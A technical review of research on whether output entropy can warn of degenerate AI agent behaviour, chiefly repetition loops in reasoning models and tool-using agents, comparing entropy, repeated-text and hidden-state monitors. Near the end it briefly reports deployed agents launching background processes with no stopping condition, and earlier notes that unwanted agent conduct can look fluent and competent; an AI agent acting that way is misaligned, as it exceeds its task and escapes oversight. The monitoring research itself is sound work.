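# Output entropy as a runtime warning sign for degenerate agent behaviour

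## Output entropy, agents and the failures it might reveal

Output entropy measures how widely a language model spreads its probability over possible next outputs. It is near zero when one continuation holds almost all of the probability and high when many continuations share it. Software can calculate it while the model is still writing, which makes it a natural candidate for a warning sign in AI agents, where a language model works through a task over many steps, using tools, often with nobody watching. Agents sometimes repeat one step until their budget runs out, and sometimes they become incoherent. On the face of it, repetition should come with unusually low entropy and incoherence with unusually high entropy.

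### From next-token probabilities to an agent

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it uses the context (the instructions, the request and everything written so far) to compute a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software then samples one token (draws it at random according to those probabilities), appends it to the context and runs the model again.

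Temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. The software divides every logit by the temperature $T$ before applying the softmax. A $T$ below 1 widens the gaps between likely and unlikely tokens, and a $T$ above 1 narrows them. At $T = 0$ the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested open reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. All of them got stuck repeating text at low temperatures, and did so less as the temperature rose.

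So far this is a text generator. What makes it an agent is the harness, the software around the model that runs its tools, keeps its history and determines when it stops. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaDiana*, set out the cycle step by step:

1. The harness builds a context from the task and sends it to the model.
2. The model produces an output. If that output is a final answer, the run ends.
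3. Otherwise the harness looks for an action in the output, such as a command to run, and checks that the action is permitted.
4. The harness executes a permitted action and collects the result. If the action is malformed or forbidden, the model normally gets an error message instead.
5. The harness adds the result to the context, and the cycle repeats until the model answers, a budget runs out or an error ends the run.

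An agent's trajectory is the full record of its reasoning, actions and results, and it depends partly on the harness. In one matched example from Zhou and colleagues, the same model answered the same question under three harnesses. One returned a computation error, which the model then corrected; another refused a shell command; the third returned shell results directly. All three runs ended in the same answer. Any entropy reading from such a run therefore reflects both the model and its harness.

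### Shannon entropy

For a set of options with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, the Shannon entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

The quantity $-\log_2 p_i$ measures how surprising option $i$ would be, and the formula averages that surprise over the options. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit.

If four possible next tokens have probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. The first token contributes about 0.04 bits because it is very likely and so hardly surprising, and the others contribute about 0.07 bits each because they are surprising but rare. If all four have probability 0.25, each contributes 0.5 bits and the entropy is 2 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of options, which is about 1.2 in the first case and exactly 4 in the second.

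Many papers calculate entropy with natural logarithms, which gives a result in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits. In *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Pesaranghader and Li (2026) give the example of a central bank that is expected to "raise" (0.6), "cut" (0.3) or "hold" (0.1) interest rates. They report an entropy of 0.90, which is in nats and equals 1.30 bits.

Temperature changes the entropy even when the model and context stay the same. Halving the temperature lowers the entropy of the 0.97 distribution above to about 0.005 bits, and doubling it raises the entropy to about 1.15 bits, so an alarm threshold tuned at one temperature will not carry over to another. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) and *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (Dong, Mao and colleagues, 2025) both include temperature in their entropy formula, so their figures describe the distribution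 that the software samples from.

### Five quantities with one name

**Token entropy** is the formula above applied to the model's distribution over the next token. It is a property of a position in the text, not of the token that appears there. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* points out that the same token can appear twice in one response with different entropies.

**Action entropy** measures the agent's uncertainty about a whole action, using the probabilities of the tokens that express it. If an agent has four legal moves on a grid, a monitor can score all four. It can't list every possible free-form search query or shell command, so it has to approximate the entropy. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) describes this difficulty for any output that spans several tokens. Calculating the entropy correctly requires the distribution over all possible sequences, but commercial interfaces return probabilities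 only along the sequence that the model produced.

**Tool-call entropy** can be computed without access to the model's probabilities. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) calculates it over a sliding window of five steps, from the share of calls that go to each tool. It ranges from zero, when all five calls go to the same tool, to about 2.3 bits, when each goes to a different one. The calculation ignores the calls' arguments, so an agent that reads five different files scores the same as one that reads a single file five times.

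**Semantic entropy** measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. The monitor sends the model the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing and calculates the entropy of the group sizes. In an example from Pesaranghader and Li, four answers out of five confirm that a bank's profit rose and one contradicts it, which gives an entropy of about 0.72 bits. Five confirmations would give zero, however varied their wording. This requires several model calls where the agent needed one.

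**Policy entropy** describes a model's overall behaviour rather than its output at a particular moment. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) defines it as token entropy averaged over each response the model generates, then over a dataset of prompts. Developers track it during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful outputs and so tends to concentrate probability on them.

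| Quantity | Computed from | Model probabilities? | Repeated sampling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Distribution over the next token | Yes | No |
| Action entropy | Probabilities of the tokens that express one action | Yes | No, if the monitor can list the actions |
| Tool-call entropy | Share of each tool in a recent window of steps | No | No |
| Semantic entropy | Share of sampled answers in each group of meaning | No | Yes |
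| Policy entropy | Token entropy averaged over many of the model's outputs | Yes | Yes, across many prompts |

Tool-call entropy and token entropy can differ at the same step. For example, an agent could call the same tool repeatedly with highly uncertain arguments, which would mean low tool-call entropy and high token entropy. A claim that "entropy fell before the failure" is therefore hard to use unless it specifies which entropy was measured.

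### Working from a partial list of probabilities

Anyone running an open-weight model can see the whole next-token distribution, but customers of a commercial interface usually see much less of it. When *Certain but not Probable?* appeared, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned only the 20 most probable tokens. The usual remedy, which Zhou and colleagues adopt, is to rescale the top $K$ probabilities so that they sum to one and compute the entropy of the result.

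Estimating entropy from only the most probable tokens can only underestimate the true value, because every omitted token is at least as improbable as the ones kept. The size of the error depends on the tail, and it is tiny when one token holds nearly all the probability. Suppose instead that 20 tokens share 90% of the probability equally, and 10,000 others share the remaining 10%. The true entropy is about 5.7 bits, but the top-20 estimate is 4.3 bits, which is the highest value 20 tokens can produce.

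A runtime alarm for repetition loops, where entropy is near zero, therefore loses little accuracy by estimating entropy from only the top 20 tokens. The estimate is least accurate for the incoherent output that an alarm might also need to detect.

When an interface doesn't return token probabilities, Pesaranghader and Li suggest either sampling many generations and counting which token comes next, or running the text through a second, open-weight model. The second method takes less compute, but it measures the second model's uncertainty about the text, which may differ from the original model's.

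### What counts as going wrong

A loop is repetition of the same text or equivalent actions without progress. Researchers use different criteria to detect one. Pipis and colleagues count a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appears in it at least 20 times. *DeLoop* (2026) requires the same tool call with the same arguments and the same result. In its example, an agent counting servers on a grid searches for an unvisited server three times without marking the one it found, so it gets the same coordinates each time. *TIDE* (2026) uses a stricter criterion, requiring the agent to return to an earlier state of its environment and then immediately repeat the identical cycle.

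The choice of test affects how good an alarm looks. A program that checks every minute whether a job has finished, and reads "still running" each time, is looping by the *DeLoop* definition, but Zhou and colleagues explicitly exclude appropriate polling, justified retries and independent checks of a result.

Drift is a gradual loss of coherence or of the original task. Zhou and colleagues label a run as drift when the agent keeps working on something other than its goal, with no justified path back to it. They don't count a relevant line of enquiry that the agent later abandons. Khanal and colleagues use the broader term "meltdown" for an agent that stops making coherent progress and starts repeating tool calls, contradicting earlier observations or inventing tool results. The term covers both loops and drift, which is awkward here because the two should push tool-call entropy in opposite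 directions.

The other two failures arise in training and persist in the deployed agent. Entropy collapse is a large fall in policy entropy during reinforcement learning. Some fall is expected, because a model should become surer of what to do as it learns a task. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents over trajectories of more than 75 tool-using turns, uses the term "premature entropy collapse" only for a sharp drop while the reward is still below the level it could eventually reach. After such a drop, an agent can keep making many tool calls while following nearly the same search path each time.

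Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) coined the term "template collapse" in *RAGEN-2* for agents whose reasoning varies from sample to sample but no longer depends on the input. Entropy measures variety within a single input, so it can stay high during template collapse.

Many bad outcomes fall outside this list. The most common is the ordinary wrong answer, where the agent works coherently but gets the result wrong. Low entropy does not rule this out. Zhou and colleagues found long, low-entropy trajectories that ended in incorrect answers, and Pesaranghader and Li note that entropy fails completely when a model repeats the same falsehood with high certainty. Unwanted conduct also need not be degenerate, and an agent can act fluently and appear competent while doing something it should not do. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026), which uses "meltdown" in a different sense again, reports that some unwanted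 conduct becomes more frequent with greater reasoning effort.

### Judging a warning sign

An alarm compares a reading with a threshold. The detection rate is the share of failing runs on which it sounds, and the false positive rate is the share of healthy runs on which it sounds. *TRACER* (2026), a study of failing dialogues, counts a healthy dialogue as a false positive if the alarm sounds at any turn, so longer runs have more chances to produce one. If each step independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, a healthy run of 100 steps would set off the alarm 63% of the time. Entropy also spikes in healthy runs. Dong and colleagues observed a sharp rise in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool call.

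A stricter threshold reduces false positives but also catches fewer failures, and so does requiring the signal to last longer. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built a loop predictor that uses a model's internal activations rather than its entropy. On one 7-billion-parameter model, it gave early warning of 74% of loops, with a false positive rate of 24%. When they dropped the requirement that the signal persist over several consecutive steps, it gave early warning of 82% of loops, but the false positive rate rose to 44%.

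AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen failing case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't measure when the alarm sounds, which requires lead time, the number of tokens or steps between a warning and the failure it warns of.

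An alarm can be very good at detecting repetition loops and still rarely warn of them in advance. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, tested alarms for these loops in three models. On one of them, Apertus-8B-Instruct, an alarm based on average token entropy over a recent window reached an AUROC of 0.997 and caught essentially every loop, with false alarms on 6.2% of healthy responses. But its median first alarm came 536 tokens after the loop had begun, and only 11% of its first alarms came before. A rule that only checks whether a response has hit the length limit, and so cannot give early warning, scored even higher, at 0.999.

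Part of that delay arises because De Negri and colleagues count a loop as starting at the first token of its first pass, before any text has repeated. A later starting point would shorten every delay, but AUROC would still fail as a measure of warning, because a response's score is its highest reading anywhere, and that reading usually comes well into the loop.

How useful entropy is as a warning sign depends on whether it changes before the failure, only during it, or not at all. A change beforehand would leave time to stop the agent or resample the step. Detecting a change during the failure can still save the rest of the budget, but it can't undo what the agent has already done. The timing may well differ between failures, and even within one. Duan and colleagues saw token entropy drop towards zero as loops set in, but in loops of repeated statements they also found a cluster of typically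 high-entropy words, such as "But" and "Wait", just before the repetition started.

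## How reasoning models fall into repetition loops

Language models were known to repeat themselves long before anyone built agents from them. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) generated thousands of short passages with GPT-2 Large, a 762-million-parameter OpenAI model. Under greedy decoding, 73.66% of the passages got stuck repeating a phrase within 200 tokens, compared with 0.28% of human-written text. Temperatures below 0.9 also sharply increased repetition. Sampling from the model's full distribution almost eliminated repetition but made the text incoherent, because tens of thousands of individually improbable tokens add up to a sizeable chance of picking a bad one.

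Holtzman and colleagues also found that the model's probability for a phrase rises each time the phrase appears, which helps to keep a loop going. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including randomly sampled ones.

Looping became less severe as models grew and their training data improved. Pipis and colleagues found it widespread again in reasoning models, including some whose ordinary instruction-following counterparts barely loop. This may be because reasoning models learn from text full of restating and backtracking, either of which can return the model to a point it has already passed. These loops occur within one stretch of generated text, unlike an agent's repeated tool calls.

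### How often they loop

Pipis and colleagues tested models on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures, with a limit of 30,000 tokens per response. Several of the models were distilled, meaning they were smaller "student" models trained to imitate text written by a stronger "teacher".

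Under greedy decoding, the smallest models looped most. Among Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the loop rate was 76% at 1.5 billion parameters, 49% at 7 billion and 37% at 32 billion. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop about as rarely as the teacher, so the gap suggests errors in what the student learned. OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more on harder problems, in 51% of responses to the hardest and 13% of responses to the easiest.

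These rates depend on a strict definition of looping, in which the same 30-token sequence appears at least 20 times. When Pipis and colleagues relaxed it to a 10-token sequence appearing ten times, QwQ-32B's rate rose from 4% to 49%. They read responses that only the looser rule flagged and found nearly all were false positives, such as a long algebraic expression the model needed to write repeatedly.

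### A hard choice beside an easy retreat

The first cause that Pipis and colleagues propose arises when the right next step is hard to identify and an easy step backwards is available. They set this out as a small learning problem. Suppose there are $n$ equally common kinds of context. In context $i$, the training text takes the correct move $a_i$ with probability $1-p$, and otherwise takes an easy move $a_0$, which is the same in every context. A learner that can't tell the contexts apart has to use one set of probabilities, $q_0, q_1, \ldots, q_n$, for all of them. Training minimises its average surprise at the next move:

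$$-p\log q_0 \;-\; \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i .$$

Since the probabilities must add up to one, this expression is smallest when each probability equals the weight in front of its logarithm. The learner therefore gives the easy move probability $q_0 = p$ and each hard move probability $q_i = (1-p)/n$.

For example, a maze might have a start point and a junction with five branches, only one of which leads to the goal. The training walks move towards the goal with probability 0.7 and go back to the start with probability 0.3. A model that can't tell which branch is correct splits the 0.7 evenly, giving each branch 0.14, so going back is the most likely single move. Under greedy decoding, the model goes back to the start, and it does so again each time it returns to the junction because the probabilities haven't changed. Three indistinguishable branches would be enough to cause this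 loop, since each would get only 0.23.

This complicates an entropy alarm, because the loop starts when the model is uncertain, and its entropy is unusually high at that moment. The model's entropy at the junction is about 2.5 bits, compared with 0.9 bits for a perfect learner, which knows the right branch.

Pipis and colleagues tested the idea by training a small model from scratch on mazes of this kind. Under greedy decoding, it moved back and forth between the start and the junction and reached the goal in only 5.5% of cases, below the 20% expected from picking a branch at random. These figures come from the current version of the paper. After publication, Taehyun Kim pointed out that the training code did not mask padding tokens, the filler that makes training examples the same length, so the team retrained the affected models. This changed some details but not the main conclusions, and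 the error did not affect the experiments on existing reasoning models.

Some evidence suggests that the same mechanism operates in real reasoning. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on a problem about pairing letters, repeatedly restating that each pair is in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the response just before the final loop and sampled 50 continuations each from the student and the teacher at temperature 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations contained a useful insight, compared with one of the student's. This is a single example, and nobody can list every possible next step in real reasoning, as is possible in a maze.

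### Small errors that persist

The second cause can produce loops even without a hard choice. Here the training walks pick one of the five branches at random, return to the start if it is wrong, and try again. A perfect learner would give each branch a probability of 0.2. The trained model came close, but its small errors tended to persist between visits to the junction. The most probable branch stayed the same on 80% of consecutive visits. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable branch, even if its lead is tiny, so the model kept trying the same one or two branches and reached the goal in only 44% of cases.

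Copying earlier choices can't fully explain the model's repetition, because its second most likely branch, which greedy decoding never takes, was also unchanged on 60% of consecutive visits.

Entropy is even less helpful in this case. If the five probabilities were 0.25, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.15, the entropy would be 2.30 bits, against a maximum of 2.32. No practical monitor could tell this model from a perfect one, even though this model loops under greedy decoding and the perfect one, which makes a fresh random choice on each visit, does not.

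### Why temperature treats the symptom

Raising the temperature makes the model less likely to take its most probable move every time. In the first maze, the chance of going back from the junction is 90% at temperature 0.2, 48% at 0.5 and 30% at 1. This drop is enough to break up most loops. But the model gives the five branches equal probabilities, and they stay equal at any temperature. At temperature 1 the model takes the correct branch on 14% of its visits, while a perfect learner would take it on 70%.

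The trained models behaved accordingly. At higher temperatures the model looped much less, but its accuracy rose only to about 20%, no better than guessing. Pipis and colleagues then added wrong turns to the training walks so the model could learn to try another branch after a failure. At temperature 1, this version reached the goal 72% of the time, but its walks averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner.

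Raising the temperature works much better for the small, persistent errors. Accuracy rose to about 99%, and at temperature 1 the model's walks were almost exactly the right length. Temperature is a reasonable remedy when the learned probabilities are nearly right. Real reasoning models seem to have larger errors as well, since the OpenThinker3 students still wrote longer responses than their teacher at temperatures where looping had largely disappeared.

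### Loops of digits and loops of statements

AIME problems cause relatively few loops at ordinary temperatures, so Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to provoke them. Three of its seven tasks involve long arithmetic, such as extracting a square root to hundreds of decimal places. The other four involve long chains of dependent reasoning, including the Tower of Hanoi and puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. At temperature 0.6, the 7-billion-parameter R1-distilled Qwen model looped on 62% of LoopBench problems and about 7% of AIME 2025 problems. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two closed models from 2025, each looped on about 5% of LoopBench problems with their reasoning modes on.

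The benchmark separates two kinds of loop. In a numerical loop, the model repeats a digit or group of digits for more than 500 tokens, which is longer than any answer in the benchmark should need. In a statement loop, it repeats one or more sentences. Numerical loops occurred in every type of model, while statement loops occurred mostly in reasoning models.

Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1 in the same 7-billion-parameter model cut statement loops from 61% of responses to 4%, but numerical loops only fell from 31% to 15%. Other sampling settings also changed, so temperature may not be the only cause of these drops.

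Larger models seem to loop less within some families, at least on problems that were not chosen to cause loops. Duan and colleagues found no significant link between a model's size and its loop rate, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues, but Duan's figures are mixed. Among the R1-distilled Qwen models, the loop rate at temperature 0.6 fell from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion. Among three models of the newer Qwen3 family, it stayed between 27% and 31%.

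### The model repeats its meaning first

A statement loop can begin before any sentence repeats word for word. Duan and colleagues averaged the final-layer hidden states (the lists of numbers a model computes internally for each token) over each sentence and sorted the sentences of a response into 200 clusters. In the looping responses they show, the sequence of clusters became periodic well before the text did. The model was repeating the same few ideas in different words, typically in sentences like "Wait, let me think differently."

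Attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one, then helps sustain the loop. In the models examined, attention fell mostly on the very beginning of the context and on the most recent tokens. Once the recent tokens are repetitive, the model draws mainly on repeated text, so each repetition makes another more likely.

Even a stronger model can get stuck in a weaker model's loop if the loop has run long enough. In one example, Pipis and colleagues had QwQ-32B continue a response that its student had begun. When they cut the response at the student's first contradiction, QwQ-32B corrected the mistake in all five greedy continuations. When they cut it later, after several rounds of repetition, all five got stuck in the student's loop. A warning should therefore come before a loop starts, because the same intervention may stop working a few thousand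 tokens later.

### Entropy before and after the loop begins

According to Duan and colleagues, a statement loop begins with uncertainty. Just before the text starts to repeat, words such as "Wait", "But" and "Maybe" become unusually frequent, and the model gives them an unusually large share of its attention. In a comparison of 50 looping and 50 healthy responses, both measures peaked at this point. Once the repetition starts, token entropy drops sharply towards zero.

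The second half of this sequence is based on measured entropy, but the evidence for the first half is less direct. "Wait" and "But" are counted as high-entropy tokens because they are on a list of words that typically have high entropy. But a word's entropy depends on where it appears, and a model that has already written "Wait" thirty times may assign a high probability to writing it again. A cluster of these words therefore suggests that entropy rose before the loop, but doesn't establish it.

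Numerical loops seem to have no such lead-up. Duan and colleagues trace them to calculations that correctly produce repeated digits, such as a long run of zeros after a decimal point. The repeated digits fill the recent context until the model can't stop producing them.

Pipis and colleagues describe a more gradual change. They plotted the probability of the most likely next token in two looping responses from OpenThinker3-1.5B. The probabilities looked fairly normal at the start of the final loop, then rose towards 1 as the repetitions accumulated.

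The two accounts differ mainly over how abrupt the change is, which may be partly due to how they drew their graphs. The plots by Pipis and colleagues cover 30,000 tokens and use a 200-token running average, which would smooth out a sudden drop. It also matters where the loop is taken to start, because the first pass is new text with nothing for the model to copy, and the tokens become easy to predict only on the second pass. Duan and colleagues mark the start where tokens begin to repeat. By then a first pass is already in the context, so one would expect a sudden fall.

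*FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), which studies models shrunk by removing some of their weights, shows that repeated text is enough to make a model confident in the repetition. In its experiment, the input repeated the same sentence about a cemetery, so the model had not generated the repetition itself. Its probability for each token of the sentence still climbed rapidly and levelled off near certainty.

However, a model can loop without becoming more confident. In the maze with added wrong turns, the probability of going back to the start stayed near 0.3 no matter how many times the model had already done so. It rose towards 1 only after Pipis and colleagues made one training example in a thousand an endless loop. A model trained without such examples can loop indefinitely under greedy decoding while its entropy stays high. Real models have presumably all seen some repetitive text in training, so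 their entropy probably often falls when they loop, but this fall is a learned response to repetition and comes after the repetition has started.

### A warning from hidden states

If the model's ideas start to circle before its words do, a monitor with access to hidden states might notice. Duan and colleagues built one for statement loops. It works as follows:

1. They train a linear classifier to tell hidden states inside a loop from hidden states in normal reasoning.
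2. While the model writes, the monitor averages the final-layer hidden states over each new sentence and applies the classifier, which gives a score $x_i$ for sentence $i$. A higher score means that the sentence looks more like part of a loop.
3. The monitor keeps a running total, $S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r)$, where $r$ is the average score in healthy responses. This is a cumulative-sum rule, a standard method for detecting a lasting change in a noisy signal.
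4. The alarm sounds when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row, three to five depending on the model. The threshold comes from the highest totals seen in healthy responses.

An isolated odd sentence has little lasting effect on the running total, but small, persistent deviations add up. If $r$ were 0.5, a single sentence scoring 1.5 would raise the total from 0 to 1, and two sentences scoring 0 would bring it back down. Ten consecutive sentences scoring 1.5 would raise it to 10.

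Across eight reasoning models, the monitor raised an alarm before 64% to 76% of loops, with false positive rates of 24% to 34%. The average lead time for these early warnings ranged from about 1,310 to 1,870 tokens, or roughly 37 to 51 sentences, which is long enough to act on. In one test, the team inserted an instruction to conclude and give an answer. For the 7-billion-parameter R1-distilled Qwen model, 88% of responses finished their reasoning when the instruction came at the early alarm, compared with 80% when it came after the loop had started.

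The test sets held as few as 50 looping and 50 healthy responses per model, so each rate is uncertain by roughly 12 percentage points either way. The rates also may not hold in other settings, because all the problems came from LoopBench, all the responses used greedy decoding, and loops were far more common than they would be in ordinary use.

The lead times are no evidence that an entropy alarm would have triggered as early. The cluster of hesitant words suggested where to look, but the signal comes from hidden states, which contain much more information than the entropy of the next-token distribution.

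### Tests of entropy itself

Two later studies tested entropy directly as a warning sign. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) looked for signs of failure at the very beginning of a response. They gave 200 AIME problems to the same 7-billion-parameter R1-distilled Qwen model. In the first run, 43.5% of its responses were still unfinished after 10,000 tokens. Of these, 11.5% were correct, compared with 96.5% of the responses that finished.

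They then repeated the run and tried to predict which responses would never finish, using only the first 50 to 300 tokens. One predictor combined the mean, maximum, spread and trend of token entropy with the amount of repeated text and the token count. Its AUROC was between 0.533 and 0.595, depending on the cut-off. They replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with one minus its value, which slightly inflates this result. A predictor based on hidden states reached 0.561 to 0.615, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. These results don't refute entropy alarms in general, because an unfinished response isn't always a loop, and 300 tokens may be thousands of tokens too early to detect one.

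De Negri and colleagues ran the more relevant test, because they monitored whole responses and marked where each loop began. They sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts at temperature 0.7 from three instruction-tuned models. Their entropy alarm averages token entropy over the last 256 or 512 tokens and goes off when the average falls below a threshold. For comparison, they also tested a random alarm, one that measures how much of the recent text repeats, and a linear classifier on hidden states. They set each alarm's threshold so that at most 5% of healthy responses in a separate validation set would trigger it.

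| Alarm | Loops caught (Apertus / Llama / Mistral) | First alarms that came before the loop | Median first alarm, in tokens from the start of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 32% / 29% / 35% | 25% / 34% / 17% | +985 / +632 / +1,254 |
| Token entropy | 100% / 84% / 97% | 11% / 12% / 8% | +536 / +964 / +496 |
| Repeated text | 93% / 99% / 100% | 30% / 36% / 20% | +148 / +231 / +192 |
| Hidden states | 100% / 100% / 99% | 66% / 59% / 26% | −172 / −137 / +108 |

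Low entropy had almost no value as an early warning on any of the three models. The entropy alarm sounded before 7% to 11% of all loops, and random alarms sounded before 6% to 10%. When the alarms did sound, the entropy alarm's first sounding came before the loop less often than the random alarm's did, but the random alarm missed about two-thirds of loops altogether.

Hidden states did much better on two of the three models, which supports Duan and colleagues' claim that these states can carry an advance signal. But on Mistral most alarms came after the loop had begun, and on prompts from unfamiliar sources the share of early alarms for Llama fell to 20%.

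An entropy alarm has to wait until low entropy has lasted longer than it would in healthy text, which limits how few tokens it can average over. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) examined 45.9 million tokens from R1-distilled Qwen models and found that the 60% with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to their total entropy. Short runs of near-certainty are therefore common in healthy text. When De Negri and colleagues allowed false alarms on only 1% of healthy responses, an average over 64 tokens flagged just 2% of the tokens inside loops on Apertus, while an average over 256 tokens flagged 67%.

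Checking the text for repetition often detects a loop sooner than monitoring entropy. On every model in the table, the repeated-text alarm triggered hundreds of tokens before the entropy alarm, and it needs no access to probabilities. *LoopGuard* (2026) detects loops this way, checking whether fewer than 20% of the last 256 tokens are distinct and whether the text compresses to an unusually small size. It reacts only if the repetition persists. For ordinary text loops, a low-entropy alarm seems to add little to a check like this.

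Entropy may rise before a statement loop, as the hesitant words suggest. Neither study rules this out. De Negri and colleagues tested an alarm that responds only to low entropy, and they didn't use reasoning models, where statement loops are most common. Oladri and colleagues measured the maximum and trend of a reasoning model's entropy, but they stopped at 300 tokens. A fair test would measure entropy in reasoning models over the thousand or so tokens before a loop and check how often the same rise occurs in healthy reasoning.

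## Loops in agents' actions and the fall in entropy before them

Unlike a model in a text loop, which copies what it has just written, an agent in an action loop sees a new tool result before each repeat, and each result is new evidence that it is stuck.

Action loops are also harder to recognise, because the agent can vary both the wording of its reasoning and the action itself. An agent that prints a file with one command and then prints it again with another learns nothing new from the second, even though the two commands may share hardly any text.

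### When repetition is reasonable

An agent fixing a bug should rerun the same tests after every edit. The rule in *DeLoop* allows such repeats as long as the result changes. The paper's main experiments use CodeGym, a benchmark that turns coding problems into tasks an agent solves through a series of tool calls. When Qwen3-8B worked on these tasks with a summarised history, 30% of its repeated calls returned a new result.

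As with polling, the rule misclassifies repeated actions as loops when there is a good reason for the result to stay the same. If an edit doesn't fix the bug, the tests may print the same error again. The second test run then counts as a loop, even though the agent has learned that its fix failed.

A looser rule that also flagged near-duplicate calls would do worse, because it would often interrupt agents that were doing well. *DeLoop* counts a call as a near-duplicate if the agent uses the same tool with different arguments and either gets the same result or has changed the arguments only slightly. With its full history available, Qwen3-8B made such calls in 76% of its runs, and the odds of failure were about a third lower in those runs than in the rest.

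Outcomes alone can't show which repeats are harmful. Runs with an exact loop had 1.6 times the odds of failure, but runs with a repeat that returned something new had twice the odds. Harder tasks tend to take more steps, which gives agents more chances to repeat actions of any kind.

Qwen3-8B can partly distinguish loops from reasonable retries. *DeLoop* sampled Qwen3-8B's next action several times, with the full history in context, at points where the model had looped and at points where a retry was reasonable because the same call had earlier returned a different result. The model repeated the call in 16.5% of samples at the loop points and in 51.7% at the retry points.

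### How often agents loop

The table gives the share of CodeGym runs that contained at least one loop. The Qwen and Llama agents summarised their history once it passed 4,096 tokens, and the Gemini agents did so at 1,400 tokens because their runs were shorter.

| Model | Full history | Summarised history |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% |
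| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.0% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3% | 34.3% |

A single repeated call with the same result counts as a loop, so these figures include runs that looped only briefly as well as runs that never recovered. With a summarised history, Qwen3-8B's looping runs contained 6.5 looping actions on average. The model looped on 22% of the web-research questions in BrowseComp-Plus. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at the command line, it made 16.6 unproductive duplicate calls per task.

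*TIDE* measures the share of all actions that agents spend in loops, and its stricter definition produces a wider spread between models. Across five environments, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never spent more than 0.2% of their actions in loops. Mistral-7B-Instruct spent 63% of its actions in loops on FrozenLake, a game where the player must cross a grid without falling into holes. Larger models generally looped less, although gpt-oss-120b spent more than 9% of its actions looping in two of the environments.

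Agents that operate a screen get into loops more often than these results suggest. Loops made up 1.4% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's actions on one desktop benchmark and 21.6% on another, and 32.6% of Qwen3-VL-235B's actions on an Android benchmark. For most of the agents that *TIDE* examined closely, about half of the looping actions were clicks, which suggests that the agents kept missing the button they were trying to press, even though their plan may have been right.

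Across six Qwen and Gemini models on CodeGym, 59.5% of looping runs failed, compared with 33.4% of the others. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) had a model try to open a mechanical puzzle box, and counted a loop whenever a sequence of three or more actions recurred within a trial. Success fell as loops became more common, with a correlation of −0.69. The agents eventually broke out of their loops, but often too late to solve the puzzle within their budget.

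Repetition still poorly predicts whether a particular run will fail. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) list "step repetition" among the 14 failure patterns in MAST, a taxonomy built from more than 1,600 agent runs. They distinguish fatal patterns from messy behaviour that can still end in success. Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, applied the taxonomy to agents diagnosing cloud outages. Step repetition was the most common label, but with Gemini 3 Flash it appeared in more than half of both the successful and the failed runs.

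Entropy monitors cannot detect some loops. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes deployed agents that answered harmless requests by starting background processes with no stopping condition. Such a process can repeat forever without calling the model again, so there are no output probabilities from which to compute entropy.

### A slow fall in action entropy

The strongest claim for entropy as an early warning comes from work on terminal agents, which operate a computer by typing commands. In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues asked whether looping starts suddenly or builds up in a way a monitor could detect. (They are a different team from the Duan and colleagues who built LoopBench.) In their experience, an agent that starts looping rarely recovers and continues until it reaches its time or output limit.

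In runs that ended in a loop, action entropy drifted below its level in non-looping runs tens to hundreds of turns before the repetition began. Actions became steadily more predictable while the agents still appeared to be doing different things.

A lead time that long would be valuable, but only in very long runs. On CodeGym, Qwen3-8B takes 12 to 15 steps per task and has a budget of 30 rounds. *TIDE* follows its agents for 15 to 60 steps. Runs like these would end before a warning that needs a hundred turns could develop.

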